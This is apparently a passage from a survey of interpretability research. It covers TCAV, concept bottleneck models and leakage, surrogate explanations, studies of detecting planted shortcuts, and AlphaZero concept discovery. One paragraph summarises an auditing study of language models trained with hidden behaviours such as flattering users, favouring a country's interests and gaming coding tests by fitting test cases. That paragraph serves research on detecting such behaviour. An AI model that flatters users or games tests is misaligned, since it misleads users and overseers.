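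A list of TCAV scores falls far short of describing a decision rule. The score counts how often a concept raises the class score, not by how much, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets a perfect 1. It also treats concepts one at a time. A classifier might accept pictures that are striped or red, but not both. A smooth version of this rule is *s* + *r* − 2*sr*, where *s* (striped) and *r* (red) run from 0 to 1. Its slope with respect to stripes is 1 − 2*r*, which is +1 for accepted pictures that are striped and −1 for accepted pictures that are red. If the two kinds are equally common, "striped" scores 0.5, and the analyst discards a concept that the rule depends on.

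*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) uses rules of this kind to illustrate a measure of whether a set of concepts is sufficient. The measure divides the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone by the model's accuracy, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. The score is 1 when the set contains "striped" and "red". It falls to 0 when the set contains only "striped", because predictions from that concept alone are no more accurate than chance.

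It is unclear how much TCAV scores help people. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions, so that a network could recognise a cab from the vehicle or from the word "cab". Fifty online workers used heatmaps to rate how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. TCAV scores closely matched how much the networks relied on each, but the researchers made that comparison themselves. Yeh and colleagues write that people who saw TCAV scores almost always answered correctly, but the paper by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues describes no such group.

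### Building a network around concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks with two halves. The first half turns an image *x* into a list of scores for named concepts, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), and the second half computes the output from those scores alone, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). For knee X-rays, the scores estimate ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the output is the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist notices that the model has scored a blemish in the image as a bone spur, she can correct that score and see how the output changes.

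Training requires images with labels for every concept, and there are three ways to do it:

- In independent training, the two halves learn separately, and the second half learns from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, the first half learns to predict the concepts, and the second half then learns from those predictions.
- In joint training, both halves learn at once by minimising the error in the output plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ gives the model more freedom to adjust the concepts to suit the task.

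For photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, the errors were:

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck (λ = 0.01) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

(An ordinary network has no concept scores, so the last figure comes from linear classifiers that tried to read the attributes from its internal activity.)

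The bottleneck lowered accuracy on birds by at least 2.4 percentage points, but on knees it did slightly better than the ordinary network. A model with a bottleneck can still be hard to read. The second half of the bird model has 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of 112 attributes with 200 species, and the second half of the knee model is itself a small neural network.

### When a concept carries more than its name

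The bird labels are yes or no, but the scores that pass between the two halves are continuous numbers. Joint training rewards the first half for encoding any information in those scores that helps the second half classify the image. Suppose a model has to tell bedrooms from hotel rooms, and one of its concepts is "has a bed". It could learn to score beds at home 0.95 and beds in hotels 0.75, perhaps because hotels tend to have white sheets. Both scores count as "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second half can learn to answer "bedroom" only when the score is above 0.85.

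Researchers call this concept leakage. Someone who reads that the model found a bed and answered "bedroom" will conclude that it relies on the presence of a bed, and will expect the same answer for hotel rooms, but the model's rule depends on the sheets. Leakage can also cause a user's correction to produce a wrong answer. If the model misses a hotel bed in a dark photograph and the user raises the bed score to 1, the model will answer "bedroom".

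Independent training prevents the second half from learning such a code, because the second half is trained only on true labels. Sequential training does not reward the first half for creating a code, but the second half may still use one if the first half's confidence happens to be lower for hotel beds.

The bird results are compatible with leakage but do not prove it. Joint training cut species error by about four percentage points, while attribute error barely changed. However, the joint model got about one more attribute right for every three photographs, which may explain part of the improvement.

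Independent training cannot fix another problem with the bird model. The original attribute labels were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", even if its wings were out of sight. A network could therefore recognise the crow first and then infer its attributes from the species. Its concept scores would be accurate, but it would be wrong to explain that the network recognised the crow by its wings.

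*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that researchers have extended the design by adding concepts to networks after training, using language models to propose and refine the concepts, and replacing the second half with rules or decision trees. It also notes that the field lacks a principled way to correct concepts while a model is in use. None of these changes removes leakage by itself. A decision tree that splits "has a bed" at 0.85 is easy to read, but it doesn't show that the score can also carry information about the sheets.

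### A surrogate with five concepts

Fitting a surrogate requires no access to the network's interior. Researchers take pictures in which people have already labelled the objects, run the classifier on them, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from the labels. For each class *k*, the surrogate computes

score_k(x) = b_k + Σ_j w_kj × c_j(x),

where *c*_j is 1 if concept *j* is in the picture and 0 if it is not. The class with the highest score is the surrogate's prediction. A penalty during fitting pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

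In this invented example, a photograph shows a bed, a television, a lamp and a window, but no sofa.

| Concept | In the photograph? | Weight for bedroom | Weight for living room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Yes | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| Sofa | No | −1.5 | +3.0 |
| Television | Yes | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Lamp | Yes | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Window | Yes | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Constant | | 0 | +1.0 |

The total for "bedroom" is 4.0 − 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.0. The total for "living room" is 1.0 − 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the surrogate predicts "bedroom". If a person applying these weights overlooks the lamp, both totals fall by 0.5 and the answer stays the same. If they overlook the bed, the totals become 0 for "bedroom" and 3.5 for "living room", so they answer "living room".

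A surrogate's fidelity is the share of pictures for which it chooses the same class as the original model, preferably measured on pictures not used to fit the surrogate. Fidelity measures only whether the outputs agree. If nearly every bed in the data has pillows on it, a surrogate that relies on beds will almost always match a model that relies entirely on pillows.

### Same classifier, different pictures

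The choice of labelled pictures turns out to matter a great deal. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They fitted surrogates to it using two collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | Using ADE20k | Using Pascal |
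|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |

Both columns use the same network, but the datasets differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room in view.

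Methods that look inside the network have the same problem. NetDissect, for example, labels individual neurons with the concept they respond to most. Of 123 neurons, about half got very different labels from the two collections (60 by one of the paper's counts and 69 by another). Neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Neurons that respond to several concepts account for little of this disagreement, since only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labeled concepts.

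The researchers also computed TCAV's vectors for 32 concepts, once from each collection. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. It averaged about 0.09 between the two vectors for a concept. The similarity of two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons, the size used in this test, usually falls between −0.09 and 0.09, so the two vectors were barely more alike than chance. Yet each vector was good at picking out its concept within its own collection. Many different directions can separate the same two groups of pictures when there are so many dimensions, and the TCAV score depends on which one the analyst happens to get.

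Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated how closely any explanation based on these pictures could match the network's predictions. They kept the network's internal features and retrained only its last layer to reproduce those predictions. The retrained version matched the original on 63.7% of pictures with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. A surrogate that uses only a list of object names is unlikely to do better. They recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few image collections have concept labels.

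### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

A network that recognises bedrooms by their beds must be able to recognise beds. To check this assumption, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the concepts and compared how well they did with how well the network detected the classes. Their measure, normalised average precision, is higher when pictures that contain the concept rank above those that do not, and adjusts for how common the concept is.

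The median was 7.6% for the scene concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. One method explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to detect than bathrooms, though toilets were nearly as easy. The network may therefore rely on something else that bathrooms share, such as tiles, and toilets may just appear in the same pictures.

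The comparison put the concepts at a disadvantage. A network was trained specifically to recognise the classes, whereas linear classifiers predicted the concepts using features from a general-purpose image network, and some concepts had little more than ten positive examples. In Koh and colleagues' bird results, attribute error was 9.3% when linear classifiers used an ordinary network's features and 3.4% when a network was trained to predict the attributes. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they used features from a network trained on scenes, so their result is probably more reliable for scenes than for birds.

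### What 125 people did with the concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested explanations on 125 online workers with limited knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw a photograph and had to work out which of four scenes the network had predicted. The scenes were labelled with letters instead of names, so participants couldn't simply choose the one that fitted the picture.

Three groups got a weighted sum of 8, 16 or 32 concepts for each scene. As they ticked the concepts they could find in the photograph, the interface updated the four totals. The fourth group got ten example images for each scene.

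| Explanation | Participants | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Ten example images | 25 | | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would give 25% correct predictions. The concept groups had a lot of help. The researchers used only photographs for which the surrogate agreed with the network, so ticking the right boxes always gave the right scene the highest total. The interface did the arithmetic, and the accuracy figures for these groups count the scene with the highest total as the participant's prediction. The errors therefore came from people missing objects or seeing ones that weren't there.

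This makes the test a poor measure of whether people learned the rule. A participant could do well without noticing that a bed counts for more than a lamp, much as Davoodi and colleagues' participants could follow ProtoPNet's sum by looking at class numbers. People with example images had no totals to rely on and did almost as well in less time. The 4.8-percentage-point gap is too uncertain to show which kind of explanation is better. If the reported spread is between participants, the margin of error is about 15 points.

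Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, after seeing that longer explanations matched the network more often. Sixteen was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts, whereas existing methods use 112 to 1,197.

The evidence for this limit is mainly about effort and preference. Recognition fell as the list grew, but prediction accuracy did not, perhaps because missing one concept matters less when there are many. The prediction task used at most 32 concepts, and the study did not find a point at which performance collapses.

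Much of the burden may come from searching the picture. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study of wines and mushrooms, participants read the attribute values from a table, so they had no picture to search. Doubling the number of weights from three to six, or deepening the decision tree from two levels to three, did not significantly change how well they predicted the model's decisions. Those numbers are also much smaller, so participants may not have reached their limit.

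A short list of names may leave out patterns that the network relies on but nobody has named. Later sections cover chess concepts that had no names when researchers found them, and sparse autoencoders, which extract features from language models without starting from a list.

### Editing the explanation

In all of these studies, participants read or looked up the explanation, but people might learn a rule better by working with it. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Editable XAI* with CoExplain, a program that lets users rewrite a surrogate and changes the model to match their edits.

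CoExplain first fits a decision tree to a neural network's outputs. When a user edits the tree, the program converts it into an equivalent network, in which a pair of neurons represents each threshold and later layers combine the thresholds with "and" and "or". If the user then asks for improvements, the program trains the new network on data, either adjusting only the thresholds or also reorganising the tree. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the user's version. The program presents the result as another tree, which the user can accept or reject. In the study, the trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases.

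The 43 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, predicted a model's output on income, house prices and heart disease, using tables of four or five attributes. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it without help, and the third could edit it with CoExplain's suggestions. These are their accuracies before they saw the explanation for each case:

| Task | Read only | Edit alone | Edit with CoExplain |
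|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| House prices | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% | 89.2% | 84.4% |

With the tree in view, the editing groups scored between 87% and 94%, and the reading group between 62% and 77%.

These are large differences, but the groups were not predicting the same model. Everyone started with a guideline rule that the researchers had deliberately derived from different data than the original model's training data, so the guideline and the model conflicted. Readers had to predict the model despite this conflict, while editors could move the model towards the guideline or their own beliefs. It took an average of 13.7 changes to turn the readers' tree into the guideline, compared with 3.1 for people who edited alone and 6.6 for those who used CoExplain. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." A fairer test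 of active learning would give the finished trees to another group to read.

Editing also lowered the model's accuracy on data like its original training data, from 78.9% to an average of 59.8% when people edited alone and 69.9% when they used CoExplain. On data that fitted the guideline, the edited models did better than the original. Editing is therefore useful when the user has knowledge missing from the model, but users may also overwrite parts of a better model that they could have learned from. In an earlier study by the same team, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that reflected their own logic to more accurate guideline rules.

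CoExplain's suggestions can also change what users think. One participant was puzzled that the program gave age a low priority, but came to accept that age was not a strong factor. Another, whose changes the program kept rejecting, thought "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". The first may have learned something about the task, but the second may only have deferred to the program. To distinguish learning from deference, the researchers would have had to test whether participants could give the true answers without the model.

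### Carrying an explanation over to a second model

Another sign that someone understands an explanation is that they can reuse it in a related situation. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, studied people who had learned the weights of one surrogate and then needed those of another. For example, someone who knows how a model estimates the risk of diabetes could learn the heart disease model as a list of changes: body mass index has about the same influence, age counts for 1.6 times as much, and blood sugar works in the opposite direction with about a fifth of the strength. The researchers penalise changes when fitting the two surrogates, so many weights stay the same and people have less to remember.

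In an experiment with 400 people, this approach led to better estimates for the second task than showing its weights separately or giving no explanation. Participants who saw the changes also better recalled how each feature's influence differed between the tasks. In a smaller preliminary study, students who had no explanation of the second task tended to apply the first model's weights to it, which suggests why seeing the changes might help.

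A second experiment, with 222 people, kept the task the same but changed the features, for instance from body mass index to height and weight. Participants now had to use a grid of numbers that linked the two sets of features. They were again better at recognising how the features were related. But in the health version, they estimated the second model's outputs no better than people who had seen only its weights. The benefit seems to shrink when the relationship is hard to learn.

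Wang and colleagues scored these estimates against the surrogate's output, not the original model's. A participant who learned the surrogate's rule could therefore get full marks even where the original model behaved differently.

Neither editing nor transfer has been tested this way on photographs. Both papers suggest extracting concepts from images and then treating the concept scores like columns in a table. That would give people a familiar format, but it relies on each score measuring the concept it is named after. A user could edit a rule about beds without knowing that the bed score also depends on the sheets.

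## Searching for a shortcut the user does not know about

A list of concepts includes only what somebody has thought of. Some models rely on features that nobody would think to list, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. When such a feature is spurious, the model has learned a shortcut. Accuracy tests often miss shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the test data often contain the same spurious features as the training data.

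*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In its example, an engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital tag.

### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model uses it

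The researchers used hand X-rays showing a child's stage of development, knee X-rays showing the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a shortcut, they altered the training images of one class. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In other versions they added vertical stripes, or blurred the background, which is much harder to notice.

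A model trained on such images might still ignore the tag, so the researchers measured its reliance with a "spurious score". They took untagged images that the model did not place in the pre-puberty class, added the tag, and calculated the fraction that moved into that class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85. Normal models trained for comparison scored below 0.1 for every class and all three planted features.

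In this design, the researchers can check explanations against a known answer. Baer and colleagues could also do this with their made-up classifier, but here the explanations come from real trained networks.

### Heatmaps that mark a tag the model ignores

The study measured how alike two heatmaps looked on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. It used this scale in several comparisons:

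- **Known shortcut:** the shortcut model's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score means that the method finds the tag.
- **Unknown shortcut:** the shortcut model's heatmap of an untagged image, compared with the normal model's. A high score means that a user who sees only untagged images has little to alert her.
- **False alarm:** the normal model's heatmap of a tagged image, compared with the same ideal heatmap. A high score means that the method highlights a tag the model does not use.

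The first three columns of figures below are for the tag on hand X-rays. The last repeats the first comparison for blurred backgrounds.

| Heatmap method | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the plain slope for each pixel) | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad (slopes averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
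| Guided backpropagation (slopes that keep only positive signals) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. By that standard, all four methods found a tag the researchers already knew about, but none found the blur.

False alarms are a serious problem for anyone using heatmaps to look for shortcuts. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more clearly when the model did not rely on it (a score of 0.76) than when it did (0.71). Guided backpropagation was best at finding the known tag on hand X-rays, but it also had the highest false-alarm score. Earlier research cited in the paper found that methods of this type barely depend on the network's upper layers, so they may highlight a tag because it has sharp edges, whether or not the model uses it. The theorems about SHAP and integrated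 gradients concern models with identical scores, but nearly identical heatmaps can also mislead an engineer.

The results for unknown tags are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem, but three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two models' heatmaps looked fairly different. That difference may not help the engineer, who has no second model for comparison. Two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce different heatmaps, and the study's tables don't include that comparison.

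The similarity scale is itself questionable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply to the study, tested the scale on heatmaps of pure noise. These scored 0.965 for finding a known stripe, when a perfect heatmap scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the two teams presumably calculated the index differently. A score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same setup.

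### Concepts that nobody tested

The researchers tested concept-based explanation with TCAV, which measures how a class score responds to a concept the user supplies. When they supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the model's reliance on it. It had difficulty detecting reliance on blur, even when they supplied blur as the concept. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

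They then left out the planted features and tested only six concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between normal and shortcut models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but they might be, because a model that relies on a tag can still respond to the wrist when there is no tag.

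The researchers also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts, so nobody has to supply a list. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Which training images mattered

The third method estimates how this prediction would change if a particular image had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each image in turn would show this, but it is far too slow for a dataset of 12,000 X-rays. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to estimate the change without retraining.

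The idea is to calculate what happens when one training example counts very slightly more than the others. Let ℓ be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. The influence of a training example on a test example is

influence = −∇ℓ(test) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(training)

The last term, ∇ℓ(training), describes how the loss on the training example changes as the model's weights change. *H* is the Hessian, a table of numbers describing how the average training loss curves as the weights change, so *H*⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. The first term converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the loss on the test example. Removing one of *n* examples is like reducing its weight in the average loss by 1/*n*, so the estimated change in the test loss is the influence multiplied by −1/*n*.

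For example, suppose a model's only weight is the average of 100 training values and equals 3, and one of those values is 6. With half the squared error as the loss, *H* is 1, and the 6 pulls the weight upwards with a strength of 3. The formula predicts that removing it will lower the weight by 3/100, or 0.03. The average of the other 99 values is 2.9697, so the actual drop is 0.0303.

The estimate assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl, and that training has reached it. A deep network violates these assumptions. For a network with a million weights, *H* also has a trillion entries, so software approximates the calculation without writing *H* out. Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining on a simple classifier of handwritten digits and found a close match. They argue that the estimates remain useful for neural networks, but Adebayo and colleagues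 cite later work that found the estimates fragile and sometimes inaccurate for deep networks.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore calculated the influence of training examples on a linear surrogate of each network. The surrogate's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's, and the ranking applies to the network only as far as the two models agree.

For a tagged X-ray, the training images at the top of the ranking were more often tagged when the model relied on the tag. A user who noticed the tags could work out the shortcut. But the top images also belonged to the correct class more often, as expected when every tagged training image belongs to the same class. People commonly take a match in class as a sign that a model has learned the right thing. For untagged X-rays, the measure showed no significant difference between the models.

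### What 200 people recommended

The researchers also asked 200 people to assess dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious features and others did not. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

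| What participants saw besides predictions | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. TCAV had an advantage because its chart can show the spurious feature's name next to a score, while viewers have to find the feature themselves with the other two methods.

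Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people without a warning, which is right if "effective" means getting people to reject the model, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. However, unwarned people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the shortcut model one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations may have made some people uneasy. Influential images lowered the ratings of both models equally, which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general instead of helping them detect the shortcut. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this, and we can't tell from a rating whether anyone had found the tag.

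### Confirming a suspicion and forming one

The engineer can test the tag with any of the three methods, but only once she suspects it. She can examine heatmaps of tagged images for the class that the tag predicts, give TCAV the tag as a concept, or look up the training images that most influenced the model's prediction for a tagged image. A better test is to paste the tag onto some X-rays and count how many predictions change. The researchers used this test to establish that their models relied on the planted features, and it requires no explanation of the model.

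Explanations would be most valuable before she has a suspicion to test. But a heatmap of a hand highlights dozens of places, most of them bones that a model should use. If the background is blurred, the highlights might follow the outline of the hand, and she could easily conclude that the model is using its shape. A list of 20 influential X-rays is no easier to interpret, because the images may share the child's age, the brightness and the angle of the hand as well as the tag. Explanations that use a fixed set of concepts cannot suggest a shortcut outside that set.

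Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, similarly distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. They use this distinction to defend sparse autoencoders, which extract features without a preset list. Simpler methods often do better when the user already has a concept in mind, but they don't supply new ones. They add that a discovery tool can be unreliable and still useful, because people can check each suggestion directly against the data. Checking can rule out false suggestions, but it can't reveal a shortcut that the tool never suggested.

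People do sometimes discover a shortcut from heatmaps. In the husky and wolf experiment by Colin and colleagues, nobody told participants that the classifier relied on the background, yet the best heatmaps helped them predict its answers. A control group, whose heatmaps showed what tends to catch the eye and contained no information about the model, scored 61%, about the same as people without heatmaps, so the benefit came from what the real heatmaps showed. But every photograph had a background, and snow is easy to recognise. The engineer's X-rays might include no tags, or she might see a tag on every one and not suspect that it matters.

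Explanations may also be less useful than plain examples for finding an unknown shortcut. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify which attributes of artificial images affected a model's output. People who simply compared images and the model's predictions did better than people given concept-based explanations. People given counterfactual images did about as well overall as those who made the simple comparison, and identified some attributes more accurately.

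### Information that a classifier can find

In their reply, Cardozo and colleagues examined whether explanations contain any trace of an unknown shortcut, including traces that people overlook. They replaced the human user with a second classifier, which took an explanation as input and predicted whether it came from a model with a shortcut.

They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in pictures of simple shapes. For each of these features, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The second classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, where guessing gives 50%. The ranges cover the three planted features:

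| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts extracted from the model | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The most surprising results come from images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Given heatmaps of 3D shapes from this group, the classifier was still correct about 98% of the time or more. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in such heatmaps that revealed the shortcut. Learning a shortcut apparently changes how a network processes even unrelated images.

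This refutes the strongest reading of Adebayo and colleagues' result, that explanations of ordinary images contain no evidence of a shortcut. It doesn't show that a person could use the evidence, because Cardozo and colleagues did not test people, and their classifier had help that the engineer lacks. It learned from the explanations of 140 models, each labelled as having the shortcut or not, and the shortcut models in training and in the test all relied on the same planted feature. The labels didn't identify the feature, but they made the task much closer to recognising a known problem than to discovering a new one. The results don't show whether a classifier trained on models that rely on stripes would recognise one that relies on a square.

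The classifier also answers only yes or no. That could still help a developer who is prepared to discard a suspicious model and train another, and a classifier trained on hundreds of different planted shortcuts might warn of new ones. But someone who wants to understand the model's decision rule would still have to find out what the shortcut was, and could not learn it from patterns that only a classifier can detect. Similarly, in Pruthi and colleagues' film-review study, some highlights helped neural networks imitate a model but did not visibly help people.

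### Programs that suggest shortcuts in words

More recent methods try to describe possible shortcuts in words, so that people don't have to search for them in pictures. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions, have audio models describe them in words, and use a language model to find recurring descriptions for a person to read. In one case, "laughter" was a reason for predicting "applause", which is easy to spot in a list of words. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose patterns that are common in the training data but shouldn't matter, each with short code that checks whether a text contains the pattern.

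*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a program that automates the whole search. SAIA uses a language model to guess what an image model relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and revises the guess if the image model's scores do not fit. On 130 models with planted dependencies, it outperformed versions that did not check their own conclusions. It also found previously unreported dependencies in widely used models. For example, an object detector for self-driving cars was better at recognising pedestrians when there was a crosswalk.

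SAIA did worse when a model relied on more than one attribute. It found both attributes in four out of five models that required them together, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, but in only one out of five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It was also less accurate on dependencies that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's own biases limit the hypotheses it generates. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so a version with a newer model may do better.

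Forming the right suspicion is also difficult when a language model has a hidden habit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which ran many varied prompts through the model, raised this to 58%, while sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder highlighted features about competitive programming, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

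Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a language model's hidden objective. Those teams, like the AI investigator, knew there was something to find, whereas the engineer with the knee model does not.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected behaviour from real conversations. They tested whether three tools for reading a model's internal activity helped an AI predict which edits to the prompt would change the behaviour. All three tools had helped with planted behaviours, but none helped with these natural ones. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

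The team had identified the causes by experiment. For example, one language model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 out of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers' program renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one out of 30 attempts.

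## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to four grandmasters

If a model is better at its task than any person, the patterns nobody has noticed may be the ones most worth learning, even though an engineer who finds an unknown feature in a knee model will probably want to remove it. The hope behind microscope AI was that people could learn such patterns from models. Chess is a good place to try this because programs have been stronger than the best players for decades.

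Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The team published a revised account in the journal PNAS (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

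In the new study, M stands for what machines know and H for what people know. The overlap, M∩H, is large in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, even though the program had never seen a human game. The new study looked for M−H, the knowledge that only the machine has. The best-known example of such knowledge comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its move 37 in their second game surprised both Lee and the commentators.

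A list of human concepts doesn't help find M−H, the machine knowledge that humans lack, because humans already know everything on the list. Some of a program's strength can't be taught to a grandmaster because it comes from calculating far more positions than a person can. Schut and colleagues looked for the rest, which includes new ideas and new ways of using familiar ones.

### Finding a direction without a label

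Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means it helps with a task and people who have it can teach it to others. For example, a person who has learned what a beak is can find the beaks on birds they have never seen. "Unit" means it contains nothing superfluous.

In practice, a concept is a direction in one layer of AlphaZero's network, like the concept vectors for stripes in TCAV. For TCAV, an analyst collects pictures of striped things, but nobody can collect examples of a concept that nobody knows. The researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. To choose a move, the program explores a tree of possible moves and replies, guided by its network. It ends up with one line of play that it prefers and many that it rejects. If there is a reason for the preference, something should be more present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. The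 researchers looked for the simplest vector *v* that captures such a difference:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

*z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the layer's activity after *t* moves of the chosen line and the rejected line, and *T* is how many moves ahead the comparison goes. Multiplying *v* by the activity, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives each position a score. The chosen line must score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, pushes most of them to zero.

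Here is an invented layer with three neurons:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |
| After two moves | (5, 1, 4) | (3, 2, 4) |

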